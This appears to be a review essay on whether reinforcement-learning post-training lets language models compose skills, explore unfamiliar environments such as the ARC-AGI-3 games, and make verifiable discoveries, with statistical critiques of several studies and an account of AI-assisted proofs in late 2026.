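In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines several given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) sorts the answers by shape, ignoring the particular numbers, which gives 18 shapes for three numbers and 96 for four.

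They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on puzzles built from most of these shapes but left out A/B + C and 14 related shapes with four numbers. The test had ten puzzles for each shape, and the model gave 1,024 responses to each puzzle, or 10,240 per shape. The table shows five of the shapes left out of training.

| Shape | Correct uses before training | Uses on any puzzle before training | Correct uses after training |
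|---|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 1,335 | 5,631 |
| A × B + C/D | 32 | 919 | 6,570 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 18 | 619 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 19 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 29 | 21 |

This is stronger evidence that training changed what the model can do in practice than most pass@k comparisons provide. The base model never used the shape A/(B + C) + D correctly in 10,240 responses, so its average rate of correct use is below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. After training, the model used it correctly 619 times in the same number of responses, or about 6%.

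The shapes themselves were not new, because the base model sometimes wrote them on the wrong puzzles. Training taught it when to use them. The experiment may also overstate how unfamiliar the shapes were. A puzzle built from one shape can have a solution of another shape, and any correct, properly formatted answer earned the reward, so the model could have earned some rewards for shapes that the puzzle designers had left out. The solutions are also new only to this model, because four numbers allow at most 2,304 expressions, which a short program could try in a moment.

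Some combinations were harder to learn than others of the same length. To write A/(B − C/D), the model has to choose to divide A before it has worked out the divisor. The trained 1.5B model was right 61% of the time when it used this kind of shape, compared with 88% for divisions with two numbers on each side. Park and colleagues then trained a 3B model to write the operator before both operands, which requires planning ahead for either side. The difference between expressions with the long part first and those with it last mostly disappeared. A chain of steps may therefore be hard to find because an early step makes sense only given a later one.

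Variety in the training puzzles also mattered. When the model trained on a random 30% of the shapes, one of three runs succeeded, and with 50% all three did. Without the shapes that required the most planning, every run failed. In those runs, the model learned only to format its answers properly, which earned a small reward.

### When a reward for the final answer is enough

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a theory of when training can find the right chain from final rewards alone. They assume a model with a fixed set of skills that picks one skill at each step. Training changes only the picks. For each skill at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

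ρ = P(the final answer passes | the model picks this skill here) / P(the final answer passes | the model picks a different skill here)

The average push that training gives to a pick is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so training makes the pick more common if ρ is above 1 and less common if ρ is below 1, whether or not the step is correct.

Suppose the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. The number of training updates then grows roughly with S²(1 + 1/α), where S is the number of steps. If each wrong step halves the chance of passing, α is 1 however long the chain is, so training can succeed in a reasonable number of updates.

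In the problem at the other extreme, the answer is the product of a hidden selection of numbers from a row of 1s and −1s. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, so choosing correctly whether to include one number helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With 20 numbers, α is about one in 524,000, and learning takes far too long.

A poor base model can also send training in the wrong direction. In one example, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model chooses 1 or 2 at each of two steps. Choosing 1 both times always passes. Choosing 2 both times passes only if the input is 1, and mixed choices always fail. Let p be the probability that the model chooses 1 at each step.

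- If it chooses 1 first, it passes when the second choice is also 1, with probability p.
- If it chooses 2 first, it passes when the second choice is also 2 and the input is 1, with probability (1 − p)/2.
- The ratio for choosing 1 is therefore 2p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3.

A model that starts with a probability p = 0.4 of choosing correctly learns to pass every time. One that starts at 0.3 learns to choose 2 instead and ends up passing half the time. So training can lead a model away from a correct chain it could already produce.

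The quadratic growth is consistent with the earlier results on coverage, because Barzilai and colleagues count updates rather than attempts. Their procedure keeps sampling until it has enough answers that pass. If a chain has 20 steps, each step has a 10% chance of being right, and each wrong step halves the chance of passing, the model needs about 156,000 attempts for each answer that passes. That is far fewer than the 10²⁰ calculated earlier for a chain that any wrong step would ruin, but it still takes a lot of computation.

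The theory explains how a model could find a new arrangement of steps it already knows. It assumes the component skills are fixed, so it does not cover learning new ones.

### PASS@(k,T): counting attempts and rounds

A tool can supply information that a model may never produce without it, however many attempts it gets. A model that has never read about an obscure film cannot work out its director's nationality by thinking longer, but it can search for the film, read the director's name and search for that. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) therefore measures success under two limits. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction with its environment. With T = 0, it is the ordinary pass@k.

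They estimate it from n runs, of which c succeed:

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen runs failed. If 2 of 64 runs succeed, the estimate for k = 32 is about 75%. For k = 64, it is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% otherwise.

The study used 100 test problems of each of three types:

- Mathematics problems from MATH500, with no tool. Training did not include mathematics, so these served as a control.
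- Comparison questions from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that each draw on two paragraphs. The agent can look up the two items separately.
- Bridge questions from the same collection, which require chained retrieval. The agent has to find something in the first paragraph in order to know what to search for next.

The only tool was a keyword search over ten paragraphs, two of which held the evidence. All the agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained with GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer, and another with supervised fine-tuning on one worked example per question. Both trained on the same 200 questions, half comparison and half bridge. Each agent then attempted every test problem 64 times at each of several limits on the number of rounds.

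The tool itself had the largest effect. The table shows how many of the 100 bridge questions each agent answered at least once in 64 runs.

| Rounds allowed | Untrained agent | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 |

A single search raised the number of questions the untrained agent answered from 3 to 67, while reinforcement learning added 4 at the five-round limit. Many of these questions therefore do not need a chain of searches, although Zhai and colleagues describe bridge questions as impossible to answer with one search. Neither agent improved much after two rounds, so reinforcement learning did not teach the model to use longer chains.

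More rounds can even hurt performance. The untrained agent's first-attempt success on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five, perhaps because it kept searching when it should have answered. Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@(k,T) never falls as T rises, but their proof assumes that an agent ignores rounds it does not need.

### Is the expansion real?

Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do. On bridge questions, the untrained agent solved 77. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, including 5 that the untrained agent missed, but failed 1 that the untrained agent had solved. The fine-tuned agent solved 73, gaining 3 and losing 7 compared with the untrained agent.

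A simple test shows how easily chance could produce these counts. If two agents were equally capable, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to favour either. Six such problems would split 5 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, in 14 of 64 equally likely outcomes, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.22. The same calculation gives the following results for the other comparisons.

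| Comparison | Gained | Lost | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against untrained, mathematics | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning against untrained, comparison questions | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning against untrained, bridge questions | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning against untrained, mathematics | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning against untrained, comparison questions | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
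| Fine-tuning against untrained, bridge questions | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning, bridge questions | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

The main result is therefore weak evidence. The 5 to 0 split in mathematics is less likely to be due to chance, but mathematics was a control task that the fine-tuned agent never practised. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives reinforcement learning 10 gains and 2 losses, with a p-value of about 0.04. This makes some benefit for search more plausible, but it does not support the claim that expansion is specific to chained retrieval, because comparison questions showed the same split.

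The 9 to 1 split against fine-tuning is stronger evidence, although it is one of nine possible comparisons between three agents on three tasks. An agent can also beat a fine-tuned one without exceeding the untrained one, so the split doesn't show that training extended what the model can do. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the agents learned, because both saw the same questions. But reinforcement learning used about 16,000 runs on those questions, while fine-tuning used only 200 examples built from a template. Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning preserved coverage better than DAPO on mathematics, so the quality and variety of the examples may matter a great deal.

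Zhai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling their results, simulating 64 new runs of each problem at its observed success rate. A problem with no successes in the original 64 runs has an observed rate of zero, so it stays unsolved in every simulation, even though its true rate could be as high as 4.6% by the bound given earlier. The simulation therefore can't show that the untrained agent would have solved any of the five "new" questions in a different set of runs. Even so, the 95% ranges for bridge questions overlap, with 2 to 8 gained and 1 to 5 lost.

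The size of the gain also depended on when training stopped. At step 850, the agent solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the untrained agent. At step 1,000, it solved 81, although the average training reward had not trended upward between those steps. With only one completed training run, it is hard to tell steady progress from ordinary variation between checkpoints.

More attempts could also close much of the gap. The untrained agent's success on bridge questions rose from 67.5% within 16 runs to 77% within 64, or nearly five points per doubling. At that pace, 128 runs would bring it to about 82%, slightly above the trained agent's score within 64. The trained agent's score was still rising too, so it might stay ahead, but its measured advantage is roughly what the untrained agent would gain by doubling its attempts. On the first attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse, at 33.5%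 against 36.3%.

### What changed in the agent's behaviour

Zhai and colleagues attribute their results to training that "reweights" strategies the base model already had. They measured the base model's perplexity on each part of 200 successful runs by the trained agent. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. It was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning, so the base model would readily have written most of the same queries.

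In the five questions that only the trained agent solved, the untrained agent usually found the first paragraph but then repeated the question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent began with a nearly identical search, but then copied the linking name directly into the next step. This resembles what Cheng and colleagues found with invented biographies, where the improvement also came from connecting two pieces of information.

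Fine-tuning changed the agent more than reinforcement learning did. In 64 runs per question, the untrained agent produced an average of 40 different sequences of searches, compared with 46 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning and 15 for the fine-tuned agent. This narrower range of searches may explain why the fine-tuned agent could not answer some questions that the untrained agent could.

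These results are new in only one of the four senses distinguished at the start, and only provisionally. Correct answers to the five questions were too improbable for the untrained agent to produce within 64 runs. The search strategy was already in the training data, since half the training questions called for the same kind of chain. People had already written both the questions and the paragraphs that answer them, so the answers were not new to human history. The answers also lay within the untrained agent's search space. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts, but by the softmax argument, almost no such problems exist for a model that can write any query and any answer.

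Larger agents may show larger effects. The software-repair agent that Golubev and colleagues trained has about ten times as many parameters as this search agent, and within ten attempts it solved nearly twice as many tasks as the untrained model. Ten attempts are too few to show what the untrained model would solve with hundreds. Zhai and colleagues list a 14B model, other sampling temperatures and publicly released search agents as cases to test next. Several training runs and a few hundred more bridge questions would also help. If 30 questions changed and the ratio was still 5 to 1, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

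## How well do agents explore environments they have not seen before?

The search agents that Zhai and colleagues tested had practised the same kind of question in training, so their success is weak evidence of how agents cope when they do not know the rules. An agent that does not know the rules has to act to learn how its environment works. If its number of actions is limited, it must divide them between exploration (acting to gain information) and exploitation (using existing knowledge to earn reward).

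Suppose one lever always pays 5. An untried lever has a 20% chance of paying 10 every time, and otherwise always pays nothing. A single pull shows which it is. With N pulls left, the known lever earns 5N. Trying the other lever first earns 10N if it pays and 5(N − 1) if it doesn't, which averages 6N − 4. Exploring therefore earns more on average if more than four pulls remain.

An unfamiliar environment also helps to separate finding a policy from recalling one. If a game and its rules have never been published, the agent has no solution to recall and can get the information it needs only by playing. It can still use general methods, such as pressing each key once and noting what moves.

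### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, in a 2026 paper of the same name. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key, selects a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Language models are told only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and that they should reply with an action.

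The games require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that some things are inside others. They contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers consider two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Every level after the first, which is an easy introduction, had to remain unbeaten through up to a million steps of random play. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

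Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

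The score depends on how many actions a player uses. If h is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a is the number the agent used, then

level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and h/a]²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first scores at most 6.7%. If it takes five times as many actions as the baseline on that level, it scores 0.27% for the game. An agent that scores below 1% may still have completed some levels. A score can rise because the agent wastes fewer actions or because it completes more levels.

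Reasoning and calculation do not count as actions. The benchmark limits how much an agent can interact with the game but not how much it can compute, so it tests only one of the limits that theories of bounded rationality consider.

### From under 1% to 100%

In 2025, simple search programs did better than language models on a preview of the games. A small neural network won the preview competition with a score of 12.58%, using reinforcement learning to learn which actions were likely to change the picture. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that used no learning. It mapped the game states it had reached and explored them systematically. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on the best language models of the time.

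Frontier models still scored 0.5% or less when the full benchmark appeared in March 2026. The table combines those launch results with later scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard setup is the same for every model, while the adapted setup uses memory features that a model's developer designed for that model.

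| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list does not name the setup behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it is presumably the adapted one, since the model scored 81.2% on the standard setup. By the time ARC Prize announced Claude Opus 4.8's score of 1.5%, it had also changed the standard setup slightly, revising the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. The earliest scores are therefore not strictly comparable with the rest, though the change probably explains little of the rise from 0.5% to 81.2%.

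Knowledge of other games sometimes hindered the earlier models. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the familiar game's rules. Completing a level could also mislead them about how a game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

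With the adapted setup and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs that planned routes through a maze game, modelled the moving patrols and checked predictions against what happened.

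ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. The older finding that language models explore too little no longer holds for the best models in games of this kind. But the computing they use costs much more than human players do. Astra's run on the standard setup cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

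### What the adapted setup supplied

The adapted setup gives a model memory by keeping its private reasoning from one action to the next and summarising the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies.

OpenAI tested both features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Turning on the two features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

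Memory also raised GPT-6 Astra's scores more than extra reasoning did. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

The standard setup shortens the history that the model's policy can use, so GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% come from the same model with different information. The adapted score is better evidence of what the model can find out, because under the standard setup the model may lose discoveries it has already made. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with the standard setup, which lets it write down everything it needs.

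Software can also give a model a strategy, rather than just memory. Before the benchmark's launch, researchers built software to help models play three of the public games and then tested it on the others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The improvement suggests that the model already had much of the ability it needed for that game. The lack of improvement on the other game suggests that a strategy designed for some games may not help with others.

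### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The ARC Prize foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. It cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the benchmark's name. The foundation's analysis of GPT-6 Astra does not address whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games, so such training may explain part of the rise.

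Practice cannot easily explain all of the results, because it does not reveal the rules of a hidden game, and turning on memory changed the scores greatly without any further training. Practice could instead teach a model how to explore, such as which experiments to try first and when to drop a hypothesis. In terms of coverage, the model would then be likely to explore well from the start. The solution to a hidden game would still be absent from the training data, but the method of finding it might be common there. Such a model would really be searching, though its skill might not carry over to other kinds of environment.

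*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition agents, built on an open model, that test guesses about a game with short runs of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The system did not train on the test games and had no separately learned policy for exploring, yet it scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. But Frieder designed it for this benchmark, and one of the submissions switched after six hours to a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from preparation.

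Testing the same models in a different kind of environment would be more informative. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and so lack the complexity of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, was impressed by Astra's symbolic models of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says that the key question is how robust this ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works.

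### Measuring exploration separately

ARC-AGI-3 counts all actions together. A poor score may mean that an agent never discovered a rule, or that it knew the rule and used it badly. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these failures by calculating the best return available from what the agent has discovered so far. The agent's total shortfall then has two parts:

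- exploration shortfall = best possible return − best return from what the agent discovered
- exploitation shortfall = best return from what the agent discovered − actual return

Suppose a maze contains coins worth 20, and an agent finds rooms with coins worth 17 but collects coins worth only 8. Its total shortfall is 12, of which 3 comes from exploration and 9 from exploitation. If the agent had found only rooms with coins worth 8 and collected them all, the entire shortfall of 12 would come from exploration.

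*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) uses a simpler measure. It divides the fewest turns needed to solve a puzzle by the number the model used, and gives zero if the model fails. A model scores 0.25 if it takes 20 turns to solve a puzzle that could be solved in 5. This distinguishes models that are equally accurate but need different amounts of exploration. Both measures require knowing the best possible result, which is feasible for a designed puzzle but rarely for a real scientific problem.

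### Choosing experiments in biochemistry

Scientific experiments are a different test of exploration, because there may be thousands of options and money for only a few dozen trials. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on seven problems of this kind. In one, a model had to choose the base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction from 1,728 possible combinations. The models could test 30 to 100 candidates in ten batches, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data.

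A score of 0 matches random choice, and a score of 1 matches the best statistical method for each problem. The models outperformed the best statistical method on two of the seven problems, but no configuration reached an average of 1.

The models mostly proposed candidates that closely resembled ones they had already tested. Their written reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, so Akke and colleagues compared how strongly each model intended to explore with three measures of its new candidates: how much they differed from earlier ones, how rare they were, and how much they added to coverage, the part of the search space the agent had sampled. For reasoning models without tools, the intention to explore was unrelated to difference and rarity, and only weakly related to added coverage. Explicitly telling the models to explore did not change any of the measures.

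Akke and colleagues then gave the models a statistical tool that estimated how uncertain each candidate's result was. The models explored somewhat more with the tool, and more still when the researchers also removed the earlier results from the prompt, leaving them available only through the tool. The models then chose uncertain candidates about as often as Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration and exploitation. This wider exploration did not measurably improve their performance.

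This seems to conflict with ARC-AGI-3, where models did much better when they remembered more. The difference may be that a few observations of a deterministic game can establish a rule that holds everywhere, while a few results from a large chemical search give little information about most of the candidates. The models in the chemical search stayed close to those results. The tool also still had all the data, so the change affected only how the model received it.

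The five models included GPT-5.4, which scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Akke and colleagues note that studies of older models, such as GPT-4, had found similar problems in simpler choices between uncertain options. The newer models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 were not among the five, so it is unclear whether they are also better at choosing experiments.

### Blind search against a coding agent

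An agent may also explore too little because it tests too few policies. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of finding policies for 14 computer games in which characters chase targets, avoid cats or play football. Every policy is a short program in a small language with built-in functions for distances and directions.

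- Blind search generated every program up to a certain size, skipped redundant forms such as double negatives, and tested the rest in the game.
- A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, wrote programs, tested them and revised them.
- In the combined method, the coding agent wrote a program with a gap in it, and blind search tried every expression up to a chosen size that could fill the gap.

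Each method had 20 minutes per game. A policy's score was its worst result over 5 to 50 random layouts, so one lucky layout could not give it a high score.

| Method | Average score, with blind search set to 1 | Average number of policies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.76 | 539 |
| Blind search | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Combined method | 1.23 | 171,000 |

Blind search on a single laptop did better than the coding agent in 11 games, equally well in two and worse in one. The combined method did better than blind search in 12 games.

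In a game called ButtonCheese, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then collects it. The obvious policy is to press the button, fetch the cheese and return. Blind search found a better policy that avoids most of these trips. The mouse circles the button, pressing it repeatedly until there is plenty of cheese, and then collects it all in one run. Blind search scored 12, the coding agent scored 9 and the combined method scored 14.

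Gumin and colleagues later showed the coding agent the best policies from blind search and asked why it had missed them. It usually answered that it had framed the task too narrowly and explored too little. A model's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, but the test counts support this one. Blind search tried about 3,700 times as many policies, including many that a programmer would dismiss as unpromising. The same coding agent did much better when it could leave the details to a fast search. Systems that evolve programs to make mathematical discoveries also pair a language model with automatic testing.

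Blind search did well partly because the researchers had designed a compact language for it. The number of possible programs grows extremely fast with their size. Even a language with one symbol and one two-input function has 26 expressions up to a depth of three, 677 up to four and 458,330 up to five. In a general programming language, blind search would only reach much shorter programs before running out of time, and a coding agent's judgment about which programs to try would matter more.

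The language also limited what the searches could find. Gumin and colleagues trained neural networks on the same games by reinforcement learning, which took an average of 140 minutes per game. The networks scored higher on average than the other methods, mostly because of very high scores in two games. In one of these, ButtonCats, a network learned to circle a button and press it rapidly, scoring 157 against 24 for the combined method. The program searches found the same behaviour, but their language did not allow programs to press the button as often, so testing more programs would not have found the faster policy.

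## What can search find when every attempt can be checked?

Blind search did well in the games Gumin and colleagues studied, partly because a computer could score almost two million policies in 20 minutes. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks this kind of testing makes discovery possible.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton described discovery as three steps in a 2026 speech, which The Decoder covered in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Variation produces different options, evaluation tests them, and selective retention keeps the ones that work so that later attempts can build on them. He sees the same steps in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning.

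A model that only imitates its data can manage the first step, producing many different outputs. Sutton says the credit for a good output usually belongs to the source material. The model has no way to check whether a new output, which departs from that material, is an improvement or a mistake, so nobody selects the good departures and they disappear.

The quality of the test matters too. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's ideas is good, and the test accepts every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. From 5,000 ideas, the test will pass about 5 good ones and 50 bad ones, and someone will still have to sort them.

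Sutton's criticism applies only to models that do not evaluate their output while in use. He accepts that the evaluation can come from outside the model, such as from a person choosing the best of several images, a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. He therefore credits several AI systems with true creativity and discovery, including AlphaGo, AlphaProof (which searches for formally checked proofs) and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent). He also includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold fits his definition less well because, although it learned from known structures and estimates its own confidence, it does not test a prediction against the real protein.

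### Does training already evaluate?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg replied that training already evaluates what a model produces. Whether this answers Sutton depends on the kind of training. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text that someone wrote, so the model gets a worse score if it assigns more probability to a better continuation than to the author's.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards includes all three of Sutton's steps, so Goldberg is right about models trained this way. But training retains habits that succeeded on past tasks, and the model's first idea about an open problem is still untested. A model can also check its own reasoning as it writes, which makes Sutton's distinction between models that evaluate and models that don't less clear. That check is weaker than an outside one, because the misunderstanding that led to a mistake may also keep the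 model from noticing it.

François Fleuret, another computer scientist, objected that the training data come from people who had new ideas. A model that imitates these people well enough might also learn their ways of inventing. Next-token prediction doesn't rule this out, but published work leaves out most failed attempts, so the data more often show which ideas people kept than how they chose them.

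If Fleuret is right, the model generates better ideas and so needs fewer attempts to produce a good one, but it still needs a way to recognise it. Inventive people also test their ideas, so a model that fully imitated them would test its ideas as well.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played its famous move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, had trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts. The network gave move 37 a probability of about one in 10,000, so sampling 10,000 moves from it in that position would produce the move once on average. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played it, and would have had no basis for choosing it over more likely moves.

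AlphaGo used the model of human play to decide what to examine first, and other estimates to decide what was good. In simplified form, its search repeatedly tried the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability under the model of human play, N is the number of continuations the program has simulated from this position, n is the number of those that began with this move, and c sets how much the program explores.

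Suppose c is 1 and the program has simulated a million continuations, nearly all of them beginning with a popular move whose P is 50%. The exploration bonus for that move has shrunk to 0.0005. An untried move with a P of one in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.1, so the program will try it unless its estimated value is more than about 0.1 below that of the popular move. If the results are good, Q rises and the program examines the move further, so enough search can overturn a strong human preference.

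AlphaGo's evaluation was an estimate, because the winner isn't known until the game ends. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and the program's estimate of its own chances didn't fall until several moves later. A later program, AlphaZero, learned Go and chess without any human games. Its success limits where Fleuret's reply applies, because it shows that search does not need people's ideas when the rules supply an exact score and games take little compute to play.

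### Evolving a program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies Sutton's three steps to computer programs:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs.
2. A language model reads some of the earlier programs with their scores and proposes a change.
3. The scoring function runs the changed program and measures the result.
4. The system stores the program and its score. High-scoring programs, along with some unusual ones, become the material for later proposals.

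One of its test problems was the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A computer can check it just by confirming that none of the 175,528 pairs of outer balls overlap. No one had found this arrangement before, and the system could confirm that it was an improvement without understanding why it worked.

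Later systems have extended the method to problems without an exact check. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a shop that must decide how much stock to order when deliveries take time and it loses any sale it cannot fill. A language model writes an ordering rule as a short program. The system discards rules that do not run or that a person could not interpret, then replays recent demand to calculate what each remaining rule would have cost. It keeps the best rule so far and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds. The shop uses the final rule until the next review.

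A rule that would have worked last month may fail next month, so the best replay score can be misleading. InvEvolve therefore also requires statistical evidence, in the form of a confidence interval, that a rule is safe compared with a standard one the shop's manager has chosen. Its rules had a win rate of 83% on artificial data and 67% on real retail data against five simple rules from the inventory literature. In another test, the search began from an established rule that orders up to a target level but caps the size of each order. It found variants that did better under several patterns of demand.

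Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the rules, rewarding it only when it wrote a valid rule that beat every standard one. Their analysis, like the formula for the divergence penalty, assumes that the untrained model already gives good rules some probability, and that the estimates are reliable even for rules the model has never tried.

### The AI proofs of late 2026

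Mathematics allows a stricter test than replay. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It gives no credit for a near miss, but a searcher can divide a proof into lemmas and check each one, with the saving from checked steps described earlier. Between October and December 2026, AI models produced five especially prominent proofs, with Lean checking the main results:

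- OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, announced the result, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about the room needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.
- OpenAI's models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.
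- An OpenAI proof established that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems.
- The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.
- An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar (December 2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, describes the "exotic" spheres in the proof, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

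All five proofs settled open questions, so their results are new. Their originality also depends on whether the methods are new and who chose the problems. The matrix and Riemann proofs give the most detail about their methods.

### How matrix multiplication reached 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, measures how quickly the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. The ordinary method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and no method can take fewer than n², because the answer has n² entries. In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Li (2026) traces how the upper bound on ω fell.

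| Year | Upper bound on ω | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Volker Strassen's first fast method |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's "laser method" |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd's refinement |
| 2026 | 2.371177 | Best published result before OpenAI's |
| 2026 | 2.258 | An OpenAI preprint |
| 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's next preprint |

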